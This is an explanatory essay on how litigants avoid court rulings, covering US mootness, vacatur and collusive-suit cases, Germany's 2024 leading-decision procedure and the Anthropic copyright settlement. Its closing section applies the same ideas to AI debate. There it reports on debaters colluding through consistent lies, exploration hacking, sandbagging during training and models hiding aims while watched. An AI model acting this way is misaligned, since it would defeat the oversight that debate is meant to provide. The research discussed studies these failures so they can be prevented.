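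The Court also cancelled the appeal court's judgment, so the city lost the precedent it had won. The manoeuvre kept gun rights away from the Court only briefly. The same association returned two years later with a challenge to another New York gun law, and the Court held that the Constitution protects carrying a handgun in public.

If a defendant could always end a case by stopping the challenged conduct, it could stop when sued, win a dismissal and start again. The voluntary cessation rule guards against this by requiring a defendant that stops of its own accord to prove that nobody could reasonably expect the conduct to resume.

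The FBI failed to meet this burden in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said agents told him during a trip to Sudan that he was on the No Fly List, which bars people from flights to, from or within the United States. He said they offered to remove him if he became an informant. He refused and later sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list without giving a reason, and an official declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information".

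The justices unanimously let the case continue. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that the declaration did not explain why Fikre had been a suspect. If the government had listed him for attending a particular mosque, for example, it might list him again the next time he went. Justice Alito wrote separately that the government would not necessarily have to reveal classified information to meet its burden. The government could not end the case just by changing Fikre's status and making a very limited promise, but the Court did not decide whether the listing was lawful.

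The Court did not base its New York opinion on this test, but the city would have had better evidence than the FBI did, because a state law that forbids the old rule is harder to reverse than an official's statement about present intentions.

Other disputes end before the courts can decide them, whether or not anyone is trying to avoid a ruling. A court can still decide such a case if the conduct is too short-lived to litigate fully and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a veteran-owned company challenged the way the Department of Veterans Affairs awarded contracts. Other firms had already completed the disputed contracts, but the Supreme Court decided the case because the work had taken less than two years and Kingdomware was likely to bid for similar contracts. A plaintiff who can't reasonably expect to face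 the conduct again normally can't use this exception, even if thousands of other people still face it.

### Cancelling a judgment after settlement

A party that has lost can still try to erase the precedent by settling during the appeal and asking for vacatur, the formal cancelling of an earlier judgment. The leading case is *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994). A lender had lost in a federal appeal court over whether the owners of a bankrupt shopping centre could keep a stake in it by putting in new money. After the Supreme Court took the case, the two sides agreed on a bankruptcy plan. The lender then asked the Court to vacate the ruling against it, and the owners objected.

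The Court unanimously refused. Justice Scalia distinguished settlement from cases that become moot by chance or through the winner's actions. In those cases, the loser cannot appeal through no choice of its own, and it would be unfair to leave it bound by a judgment it could not challenge. A party that settles has chosen to give up its appeal. The public also has an interest in keeping precedents, which do not belong to the litigants.

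The lender argued that vacatur would encourage settlement. Scalia answered that it might do so on appeal but discourage earlier settlements, since parties could "roll the dice" in the trial court and have a bad result vacated later. If settling could secure vacatur, the repeat player in the settlement model could go to trial, keep the good precedent if it won, and pay the plaintiff to agree to vacatur if it lost. A plaintiff with no interest in later cases might agree for a small sum.

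*Bonner Mall* allows a court to vacate a judgment after a settlement only in exceptional circumstances, and a settlement term that provides for vacating it doesn't count as one. A party that fears a precedent therefore usually has to end the case before the court rules, as the Piscataway school board did at the Supreme Court.

### Withdrawing machine evidence

Prosecutors can avoid a ruling on a piece of evidence by withdrawing it. They have more reason to do this when a machine produced the evidence, because a finding that the machine is unreliable could affect every other case that depends on it.

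In 2020 Chicago police arrested Michael Williams for the murder of a man who had been riding in his car. Part of the evidence came from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones and software that identifies possible gunshots and estimates their location. In 2021 Todd Feathers reported for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the software had first classified the sound as a firework and that an employee had changed this to a gunshot. The defence also said that the company had later moved the location to match the prosecution's account.

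Michael Williams's lawyers asked for a hearing on whether ShotSpotter's method was scientifically sound enough to use in court. The prosecutors withdrew the evidence instead. They later asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying they had too little evidence. By then, Williams had spent almost a year in jail. ShotSpotter denied altering evidence to suit the police.

The prosecutors' explanation could well be true, and prosecutors who doubt their evidence should drop it. But because of the withdrawal, the judge never ruled on ShotSpotter's reliability, which mattered to other defendants.

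A party may also end a case to keep a secret. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing child abuse images, and used hacking software to identify visitors who had hidden their internet addresses. The operation led to more than a hundred prosecutions. One defendant, Jay Michaud, asked to examine the full code, partly to check whether the software had done more than the FBI said. The judge ordered disclosure, the FBI refused, and the judge excluded the evidence. In March 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges to protect the classified technique, telling the court that "disclosure is not currently an option".

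In 2019, Jack Gillum of ProPublica found that prosecutors had dropped more than a dozen cases involving child abuse images after defence experts questioned the software used to trace the files or asked to test it. Officials have argued in such cases that releasing the software would help offenders avoid detection. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but it would apply whether or not the software worked.

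The law does little to stop prosecutors from ending a case this way. Judges generally can't force prosecutors to use a piece of evidence. Federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, but judges rarely refuse it, and a defendant who is about to go free has no reason to object.

### One interest on both sides

People who agree with each other can also do the opposite and invent a dispute to get a ruling. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord for charging more than wartime rent controls allowed, and the trial judge held the controls unconstitutional. The landlord had asked for the suit, and the tenant had never met the lawyer supposedly representing him. Wichita Liberty's *Can a President Sue Himself?* describes the landlord as running both sides of the litigation. The Supreme Court threw out the judgment because the case lacked an "honest and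 actual antagonistic assertion of rights".

Courts insist on real opposition partly because the Constitution limits them to actual disputes, and partly because judges rely on the parties to find the facts and the best arguments. A landlord who controls both lawyers has no reason to pay for a good defence of rent control. The resulting precedent could affect tenants everywhere, even though nobody had argued for them.

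A court can rule even when the parties agree about the law. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the government agreed with a widow that the federal definition of marriage was unconstitutional but still refused to pay her tax refund. Her claim was therefore still live, and the Supreme Court struck the definition down. In Jarrett's case, the government paid the refund without accepting his view of the law, so he got no ruling. In both cases, the government's decision whether to pay determined whether the court could rule.

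A more extreme case began in January 2026, when President Donald Trump, two of his sons and their company sued the IRS and the Treasury for at least $10 billion. A contractor had leaked Trump's tax information during his first term. When he sued, Trump could dismiss the official in charge of both agencies.

Judge Kathleen Williams ordered both sides to explain by 21 May how they could be opponents. On 18 May Trump's lawyers dropped the suit in a two-page notice, writing that "no judicial analysis is appropriate". A plaintiff can drop a suit without the court's permission if the defendant has not yet answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment, and the government had done neither.

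The Justice Department announced a settlement the same day. It included a formal apology and a $1.776 billion fund for people who said the government had been "weaponized" against them. The next day Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general and formerly Trump's defence lawyer, signed an order releasing Trump, his relatives and his companies from a broad range of government claims, including any over past tax returns. Blanche told Congress that no court could review the settlement because "there is no judge". He abandoned the fund two weeks later.

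Thirty-five former federal judges asked Judge Williams to reopen *Trump v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026) in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida. On 13 July, she found that the two sides had never been opponents. She relied on the president's power to dismiss officials and on his 2025 executive order forbidding government employees to take legal positions that contradicted his own. No government lawyer had appeared in the 109 days the case lasted. By contrast, when another taxpayer sued over the same contractor's leaks, the government fought the suit for two years before settling for an apology and no money.

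Williams inferred that the government had stayed silent because its position "would not withstand judicial scrutiny". If she is right, this is strategic avoidance with an unusually clear motive. The parties could have argued that they were real opponents, but they ended the case three days before they had to make that argument.

The judge could still punish misuse of the court after the dismissal. Tucker and Durkin Richer (2026) reported in *Judge said Trump's $10 billion leaked IRS tax return lawsuit was filed* that she found Trump's side had sued for an improper purpose and referred one of his lawyers for possible discipline. She also barred both sides from citing the deal in official proceedings as a settlement of the case, but she did not decide whether it was valid as a private agreement.

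Trump's lawyers deny any collusion. They argued that the Justice Department had weighed the claims properly and could have settled them without a lawsuit, so the court's jurisdiction had no bearing on the deal, according to Reason's *Trump's lawyers insist there is no evidence of collusion or fraud* (2026). On appeal, they added that a president and an agency he supervises can still be opponents in court. They also said that Williams had punished the lawyers without proper notice and silenced the president with a gag order, according to Law&Crime's *Trump lawyers seek 'immediate' halt to judge's 'gag order'* (2026).

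The argument that the government could have settled anyway defends the deal better than it defends the lawsuit. Williams accepted that the power to settle privately was not the question before her, but she objected that the parties had used a court case to make their agreement look legitimate while refusing to let the court examine it.

The appeal court declined on 29 September to block the sanctions immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court declines to pause sanctions against Trump lawyers* (2026). The ban on citing the deal therefore stayed in force during the appeal, Law360's *11th Circ. Won't Pause Sanctions Against Trump In IRS Case* reported. The government, which had filed nothing in the original case, has asked the appeal court to reverse the order as unsupportable, according to Law360's *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*. Blanche's separate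 order on Trump's past taxes was still in effect in August, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication. Williams had written that the order's ban on audits conflicted with a federal law against political interference in audits, but she did not strike it down.

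## Courts that rule after the parties have settled

When the parties to a US federal case settle, the court normally closes it, even if a ruling might have resolved a question for other people. In 2024 Germany gave its highest civil court the power to answer a legal question even after the parties have settled or withdrawn.

The argument for letting courts rule after the parties have settled has three premises: a ruling has value for people outside the case, the parties ignore that value when deciding whether to settle, and a court can still decide the question well after the parties have left. All three need qualifying, and the third is the most problematic.

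### What outsiders lose

Owen Fiss made the best-known case against settlement in his 1984 essay *Against Settlement*. He saw courts as public institutions that explain the values in the law, and thought a settlement could bring peace without justice. As La Belle summarises his view, Fiss also objected that settlements favour the richer side, that parties often agree to them under pressure, and that they deprive society of case law.

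The opposing view is that courts exist to resolve disputes and that precedent is a "mere byproduct". Lederman (2000) argues in *Precedent Lost* that each view describes only part of what litigation does. About 90% of filed cases settle, which reduces the number of precedents and skews the ones that remain.

Patents are the most concrete example. About two-thirds of patent suits settle in the trial court, and only about 15% end in a decision on the merits, according to studies that La Belle cites. In a typical settlement, the accused company pays the patent owner, accepts that the patent is valid and promises not to challenge it again. The company has often already paid lawyers to look for weaknesses in the patent. The settlement stops it from using their findings, so its competitors also lose the benefit of that work.

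Outsiders can learn from a settlement how much was paid, and lawyers share these amounts for car accident cases. But the amount doesn't show the reason for the payment. A bank's customers can't learn from it whether a clause in their own contracts is lawful, and if the terms are confidential, they don't learn the amount either.

Settlements also save money, including for taxpayers, who fund the courts. La Belle concedes that deciding more patent cases would add to judges' work at first, but expects it to reduce litigation later, since nobody can sue over a patent that a court has invalidated. This seems plausible for patents that their owners assert repeatedly, but much less so for a patent that would have led to only one suit.

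A ruling in a poor test case can also harm outsiders, as defenders of the Piscataway settlement said. Later courts build on earlier decisions, so a rule based on one case's unusual facts can last long after that case ends. This is a good reason to choose test cases carefully, but a weaker reason to let the parties choose, because a party that expects to lose will call the case a bad one whatever its facts.

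### What the parties leave out

Litigants do take some account of the value of precedent, and repeat players may pay heavily to prevent one. But the settlement formula includes only the defendant's future costs and the plaintiff's future gains. It omits the effect on everyone else, including other companies' customers and people who have not yet sued.

The gap is small if the two sides together represent almost everyone the rule will affect, as a trade union and an employers' federation might. It is large if one customer sues a bank that uses the same contract with a million others.

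Outsiders could in principle pay to keep a case going, just as the civil rights groups paid to end one. Suppose a ruling would be worth $500 to each of 6,000 other claimants, or $3 million in total. That is more than the $2.68 million the defendant in the earlier example would pay to avoid it. But each claimant would benefit from the ruling even without contributing, and most would never have heard of the case, whereas the defendant can decide to pay on its own. This difference in how easily each side can organise supports the second premise better than litigants' supposed indifference does.

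Although Lederman's article is about lost precedent, it concludes that courts should not treat a settlement differently just because a third party paid for it to avoid a bad precedent. This makes sense because the public loses the same ruling whether the defendant or its allies pay. A remedy should therefore address the missing ruling and can leave the settlement in place.

### Deciding without opponents

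Judges rely on the parties for evidence and argument, and a plaintiff who has accepted a good offer has no reason to keep paying for either. If a court refused to let the parties end the case, it might get the kind of half-hearted argument that the landlord in *United States v. Johnson* arranged for his tenant.

La Belle suggests several ways to get more patent rulings, most of them much less drastic than this. Many trial judges now press the parties to settle, sometimes by ordering them to attend settlement conferences, and a first step would be to stop doing so. The most radical suggestion is to treat some patent suits as "quasi class actions", so that any settlement would need approval from the judge, who would have to consider how it affected the public.

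A US federal court cannot dismiss a settled case and still rule on the legal question it raised, because Article III bars advisory opinions. Congress cannot remove this limit by statute. The limit does not apply to state courts or government agencies, and a few state supreme courts do give advisory opinions.

How much a court loses when the parties stop litigating depends on the question before it and on when they stop. If both sides have filed full written arguments about the meaning of a statute, the judges already have most of what they need. They would have much less in a case like Michael Williams's, where prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence before any hearing on it.

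### Flight from appeal

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) hears final appeals in civil cases and considers only questions of law. Many of these questions come from mass proceedings, in which thousands of people bring separate but similar claims, for example over diesel emissions or terms in gym, insurance and bank contracts. One BGH ruling can resolve the main legal question for all of them. In its 2023 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof*, the German government complained that parties were preventing such rulings by settling or by withdrawing appeals for tactical reasons. Peter Allgayer, a BGH judge, called this "flight from appeal" in his evidence to parliament.

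A company that has appealed can withdraw when it sees it is likely to lose. If a customer has appealed, the company can pay the customer to withdraw.

A 2013 reform made it harder for one side to do this alone. Once the respondent has begun to argue the merits at the hearing, the appellant needs the respondent's consent to withdraw. Some defendants had also acknowledged the claim at the last moment to get a judgment without legal reasons. Under the reform, the BGH can give that kind of judgment only if the plaintiff asks for it.

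Both limits protect an opponent only if it would rather have a ruling than money. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, said that parties to mass proceedings commonly settled out of court and withdrew the appeal before the hearing.

The 2024 law, in force since 31 October of that year, deals with agreed exits too. It works as follows:

1. A party appeals to the BGH, and the appeal raises legal questions that matter to many other cases.
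2. The BGH may designate the appeal as a leading case once the respondent has replied, or one month after the respondent received the grounds of appeal. It publishes an order setting out the facts and the questions.
3. Lower courts may suspend similar cases while they wait for the answers.
4. If the parties carry on, the BGH gives an ordinary judgment.
5. If the appeal ends without a reasoned judgment, the BGH declares it over and answers the questions anyway. It does this in a written decision, without a hearing.

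The answers don't affect the parties, whose settlement stands, and they don't formally bind anyone else. This matters less than an American reader might expect, because ordinary BGH judgments don't formally bind lower courts in other cases either. Lower courts usually follow the BGH because it can overturn them if they don't.

The timing helps with the problem of missing opponents, because by the time the BGH designates a case, two courts have usually dealt with it and both sides have put their legal arguments in writing. But the one-month rule lets the court designate a case before the respondent has replied, and a respondent who then settles may never reply. Lawyers can still send in comments, and the bill provides for their fees, but nothing obliges them to argue as hard as they would have for a client who could lose.

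Parliament argued most about suspending other cases. The government wanted lower courts to need both parties' consent before suspending a case. The Bundesrat replied that at least one side would usually refuse for tactical reasons, which would make the power almost useless. The government answered that people who want a quick decision in their own case should be able to get one. The final version, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2024), lets a court suspend a case after hearing the parties, unless one of them objects and shows weighty reasons. After a year, either party can ask to resume the case, and the court will normally agree.

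The law doesn't apply in the labour courts. The German government said that tactical exits from mass proceedings did not occur in the same form at the Federal Labour Court. It didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the two sides in labour disputes often have matching stakes, as in the earlier overtime example.

### What the forecast assumed

The German federal government expected the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) to issue about 25 leading decisions a year. It based this estimate on the number of relevant BGH rulings in recent years and admitted that nobody could predict the figure with confidence.

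It also estimated the savings for people outside the case. In its scenario, each leading decision leads people in 2,000 other disputes to settle out of court, or not to sue or appeal. The average claim is for €5,000, and taking it through three levels of court costs €9,591 in court and lawyers' fees. The scenario assumes that a leading decision saves 20% of those fees in each dispute. With 25 decisions a year, the annual savings come to about €96 million in fees, plus about €4 million in staff time for businesses.

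That is around €4 million for each decision, while the parties to the leading case are arguing over perhaps €5,000. If the estimate is roughly right, it strongly supports the first premise. But the government called the scenario fictitious and the main inputs free guesses. Halving the number of affected disputes would halve the benefit. The estimate also counts the full value of each ruling as a benefit of the new procedure, although some of the parties might have continued to an ordinary judgment without it.

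### Settling earlier instead

The procedure should reduce what a company will pay to escape a ruling, at least once the BGH has designated its case. In the earlier formula, a defendant's limit was pJ + c_D plus the expected cost of the precedent, pL − (1 − p)G. Let w be the share of the precedent's effect that a leading decision would have even after a settlement. By settling, the defendant avoids only the rest, so its limit becomes

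pJ + c_D + (1 − w)(pL − (1 − p)G).

With the same figures as before, including a $100,000 claim, the limits are:

| Effect of a leading decision, compared with an ordinary precedent | Defendant's limit if the plaintiff has a 60% chance | Defendant's limit if the plaintiff has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,680,000 | −$370,000 |
| Half | $1,380,000 | −$170,000 |
| Nine-tenths | $340,000 | −$10,000 |
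| The same | $80,000 | $30,000 |

If lower courts treat the leading decision exactly like a judgment, the defendant has no reason to pay more than the case itself justifies. A defendant with a strong case also no longer needs to insist on a trial to get a good precedent, because it can settle and get the precedent anyway.

The reform may reduce what plaintiffs receive in settlements. If a leading decision has the full effect of a precedent, the halfway settlement for a plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning falls from $1.36 million to $60,000. Most of the larger sum was payment for depriving other people of a ruling, so it is hard to say that the plaintiff had a right to it. But plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to dislike the reform, even if they want clearer law.

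The table applies only after the designation. Before that, the defendant can still prevent the ruling and should be willing to pay almost as much to do so as before the reform. It therefore has a reason to settle sooner. According to the Bundestag report, the far-right AfD, which voted against the bill in committee, objected that parties who want to avoid a ruling often end the case before there is a decision to appeal against. The law does not cover these cases. In *Stellungnahme zum (Regierungs-) Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof*, Allgayer proposed letting the BGH designate a case as soon as the grounds of appeal arrive. That would have allowed designation about a month earlier, but the defendant could still have prevented a ruling during the years in the lower courts.

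Critics most often complained about delay. The Bundesrat and the opposition Christian Democrats wanted trial courts to be able to send a legal question straight to the BGH. Under the new law, a case must still go through the lower courts first, and judges may have dealt with thousands of similar claims by the time it reaches the BGH. The law firm SZA (2024) predicted that the first leading decision would take years and that little would change in practice. Allgayer, who supported the procedure as a minimal remedy for flight from appeal, agreed that it would not produce faster rulings.

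Under the bill, the BGH is also expected to choose as its test case an appeal that covers as many of the open questions as possible, which should reduce the risk of basing a general rule on unusual facts. The GDV, the German insurers' association, whose members are frequent defendants, replied that the court would often have no real choice because only one suitable appeal might have reached it. The court could wait for more appeals, as the Bundesrat expected it to, but that would give the parties to the first appeal more time to settle.

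### The Facebook case

The BGH used the power on the day the law took effect. Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people had entered random telephone numbers into Facebook's contact-import tool to find the matching profiles. In April 2021, data on about 533 million users appeared online. One of those users sued Facebook under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He had set his number to be visible only to himself, but had left a separate setting, which controlled who could find him by his number, on its default of "everyone".

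A court in Bonn awarded him €250. The appeal court in Cologne then rejected his whole claim, and he appealed to the BGH. According to the BGH's *Leitentscheidungsverfahren zu Ansprüchen aufgrund eines Scraping-Vorfalls bei Facebook* (2024), another 25 appeals over the same incident were pending there, and a lower court had counted more than 6,000 parallel cases nationwide. At €250 each, 6,000 claims would cost Facebook €1.5 million before legal fees, and many more affected users had not sued. Facebook therefore had much more at stake in the rule the BGH would set than in this one claim.

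The court asked whether the default setting broke the GDPR, and whether losing control of one's data is a harm that deserves compensation and, if so, how much. It also asked how much detail a claimant must give, whether the mere possibility of future harm justifies declaring Facebook liable for it, and whether the user had worded his requests for an injunction precisely enough. The judges could answer all of these questions from the written arguments and the facts in the file.

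The BGH did not consult the parties before designating the case. It reasoned that the law did not require consultation and that consulting them would defeat the law's purpose. A warning would have given the parties a chance to settle first.

Neither side ended the case. On 18 November 2024, less than three weeks later, the BGH gave an ordinary judgment, as *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025) reports. The court held that losing control of personal data in an incident like this can be enough for compensation, according to the law firm Loschelder (2024).

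The case therefore produced a binding result for the parties and guidance for everyone else, but no leading decision in the law's special sense. The procedure may still have worked, because a company has less reason to pay for a settlement if it knows the court will answer the question anyway. But the parties might have continued the case without the new law, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

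The number of leading decisions is a poor measure of whether the law works, because there would be none if the threat of one always kept parties in court, and also none if parties always settled before the BGH could designate a case. It would be better to compare how often parties withdraw appeals in mass proceedings before and after the reform, and to check whether they have started to settle in the lower courts instead. It is unclear how often the BGH used the power in 2025 and 2026. The German government planned to review the law five years after it took effect, in late 2029, by considering the number of leading decisions and surveying the BGH, the states and lawyers.

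### Approval, consent and continuation

American law has nothing quite like the German procedure, but it restricts some private settlements. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of many, and most class members never meet the lawyers or see the negotiations. Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore requires a judge to approve any settlement of a certified class's claims. Class members can object to the deal, and the judge must find it "fair, reasonable, and adequate" after considering whether the two sides bargained independently, whether the payment is reasonable given the risks of a trial, and whether the deal treats class members fairly relative to one another.

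Requiring a judge to approve class settlements protects the people whom a settlement will bind, but not future claimants or a competitor that wanted to know what the law is. A judge can approve a deal as fair to every member of the class even if the defendant settled only to avoid a precedent.

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered. That person might accept a quick payment to give up claims worth far more to the government. Under the statute, the case can be dismissed only if the court and the attorney general consent in writing and give their reasons. Appeals courts disagree about whether the government keeps this veto after declining to take over the case.

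The government can use the veto to protect its own money and its other claims. In theory, it could also refuse consent to obtain a precedent. But the government is a repeat player too, so if it feared that a court would read the statute narrowly, it would have good reason to let the case settle.

The US patent office comes closest to the German approach. A company that doubts a patent's validity can ask the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to review it, under a procedure that Congress created in 2011. If the company and the patent owner settle before the board has decided the merits, the company can leave. If no challenger remains, the statute lets the board either end the review or issue a final written decision anyway. The board is part of an agency, so Article III does not require it to have two opposing parties.

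The board's decision has legal effect, unlike a German leading decision. If the board finds a patent claim invalid, the patent office cancels the claim for everyone unless the owner wins on appeal. After the challenger leaves, the head of the patent office can step in to defend the decision on appeal, partly replacing the missing opponent.

The board does not have to continue, though, and under its practice guide, parties can expect a review to end when they settle unless the board has already decided the merits. This is sensible, because companies might be less willing to challenge doubtful patents if they could not end the review by settling. But an owner can still save a weak patent by paying the challenger to settle early enough.

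### The Anthropic book settlement

Judicial approval does little to secure a ruling, as a large copyright case shows. A group of authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that training language models on the books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. But he held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library. He then allowed a class action over the pirated copies.

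Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Alsup did not approve the deal at first because he wanted a full list of the books and a clearer explanation of how authors and publishers would learn about the settlement and claim their money. He gave preliminary approval later in September 2025, after the lawyers supplied more detail, and the court has since given final approval.

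These were the right questions to ask on behalf of the class, but none concerned whether the judge's own fair use ruling was correct. Only an appeal could have produced a binding answer, and the settlement ruled one out in this case.

The settlement isn't good evidence that Anthropic feared a precedent. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a jury could in theory have awarded about $72 billion. A company would fear an award that large even if the verdict had no effect on later cases. Anthropic had also won the part of the ruling that mattered most to its future business, and could have lost it on appeal.

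Alsup could not fairly have rejected a good settlement just to get an appeal court's answer. The authors would have had to risk their $3,000 per book for the benefit of other authors and AI companies, and some of them might have ended up with nothing. Under a procedure like the German one, they could have taken the money while a higher court answered the question, but only if the case had already reached that court, and this one had not got past the trial judge.

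## Concession and agreement in AI debate

A court usually has to accept it when the parties stop arguing, but the designers of an AI debate can decide whether a debater may concede and what the judge should conclude if one does. Since 2018, researchers have tried rules ranging from letting both debaters give the same answer to making each defend a fixed side to the end.

### Leaving the original game

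OpenAI's 2018 debate game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. OpenAI let them choose because a debater that had to defend a wrong answer would earn its reward by fooling people.

A debater can also resign when it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge can't end the debate early, because it may not yet have heard an important objection. In a debate about where to go on vacation, for example, a judge who favors Bali may not yet have heard about a passport problem. A debater who changes its answer loses. If Alice proposes Alaska and then responds to Bob's case for Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she loses because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

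The third way to avoid answering is to argue that nobody can answer the question. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Alice has to win this argument, because otherwise debaters could plead ignorance to escape any question. OpenAI expected designers to notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time. Designers might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't prove it.

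All three exits still leave a winner and a loser. OpenAI considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but warned against it. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, so two debaters could collude by telling consistent lies and both collect the reward. The judge would then face the same problem as the court in *United States v. Johnson*, where both sides of the case served one interest.

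### Ceding and challenging

In 2020 Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, described stricter rules that they had developed at OpenAI by having people debate physics puzzles. Free-form debates had gone badly. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of its argument. The new rules make each debater respond to every objection:

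1. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims.
2. Each may object to any part of the other's argument.
3. Each cedes or challenges every objection it receives. A ceded objection becomes part of its own argument.
4. A new round starts on one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides the last point in dispute.

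The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so any claim that both accept counts as true.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with prime numbers. One debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the other objects that there are eight. They next dispute whether five or four of these are 10 or below, and then whether two or one lie between 5 and 10. The judge only has to check a handful of numbers and finds one prime, 7.

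"Between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, but the dishonest debater has then counted 5 twice. The rules therefore let a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would help it. Here the copy says that the range starts above 5, so the claim of two primes is false.

One false concession can change the result of a debate. Suppose the honest debater argues that there are eight primes up to 20: four up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Its opponent objects that there are five up to 10, and the honest debater concedes. The judge won't check that count because both sides now agree on it, so even a judge who follows the rules perfectly will wrongly conclude that there are nine.

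An honest debater could have a good reason to concede an objection it knows is false. The winner of the next round wins the whole debate, so a debater that challenges an objection risks losing everything over it. Suppose a debater has a 90% chance of winning if it concedes a minor objection, but only an 80% chance of convincing the judge that the objection is false. It should concede. This is strategic avoidance in the same sense as a litigant's, because a ruling on the objection would put more at risk than the point is worth.

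The judge would then draw the wrong conclusion. If a debate ends because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge must assume under the rules that it would probably have upheld each one. In the example, the chance was only 20%. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this instruction was wrong, but they had no replacement for it.

### Why silence might be evidence

The argument for trusting debaters to raise objections starts from their zero-sum reward. In the settlement formula, litigants had a reason to settle only if they could save legal costs or had unequal stakes. A zero-sum debate with no penalty for arguing meets neither condition, so the two debaters cannot jointly gain by keeping quiet. A debater that sees a winning objection gains by raising it, so if a capable opponent raises no objection, the answer is probably sound.

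OpenAI describes a debate about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it, so choosing not to reveal it is "an admission that Alice is telling the truth".

A litigant may settle today to protect its position in later cases, but repeated debates shouldn't give an AI debater a similar reason to concede. OpenAI notes that in a repeated zero-sum game, a player can do at least as well by treating each round separately. A debater therefore gains nothing by sparing its opponent in the hope of a later favour, unless the two can make side payments outside the game.

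How much a judge can learn from a critic's silence depends on how many flaws the critic would have caught. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong and the critic never objects to a correct one.

| Share of wrong answers the critic objects to | Share of unchallenged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 40% | 20% |
| None | 30% |

Gorbett and colleagues' pairs of open-weight models were close to the middle row, where silence is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

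### Debaters with other aims

Even when a debate is zero-sum in reward, a debater may want something other than reward. It might withhold a good objection to keep people from learning about a certain kind of flaw, or to keep training from reinforcing the habit of raising such objections. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

The main claim of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, is that debate training can limit the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training.

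*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides some evidence on whether reward overcomes other aims. The team trained one model to play two roles. As Alice it solved competition mathematics problems, and as Bob it criticised her solutions. A weaker model, which they did not train, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her.

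In one test, Alice was told to give wrong answers and, in some runs, Bob was told to mislead the judge. Both obeyed at first. Alice sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong, and Bob often missed her blatant errors or conceded when her maths was plainly flawed. As training went on, Alice began to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary runs. Bob kept inventing errors when the judge was weakened.

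Reward therefore overcame an instruction to lose, at least for Alice. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they leave it to later work to study aims that a model has already learned. A model that hides such an aim could behave well whenever it thinks it is in training, so this experiment provides little evidence about such a model.

### Debaters with the same blind spots

A debater that is trying to win still can't challenge a flaw in its opponent's argument unless it notices the flaw. OpenAI suggested giving both debaters the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. But two copies that share a false belief, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, will never argue about it.

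Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, calculates how much debate can add to training a single model on an AI judge's feedback. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let η measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. In Young's model, debate raises the best possible score by

√(K² + η²) − K.

Two models with the same knowledge have an η of zero, so debate adds nothing. Debate adds little when the models differ only slightly. If K is 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds less than 0.01, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2.

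The formula assumes that the debaters end up pooling everything they know and that the score correctly measures what the designers want. It leaves out weak judges who make mistakes. A critic can help such a judge by pointing out an error that both debaters can see and the judge can't, even if the critic knows nothing that the other debater doesn't. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because training with Bob helped even though Alice and Bob were the same model. Young's result is better read as a limit on what copies can discover together than as proof that debate between them is useless.

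### Objections that training never teaches

A model that could find an objection may not have learned to raise it. OpenAI described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions can help, but OpenAI didn't think it would always work.

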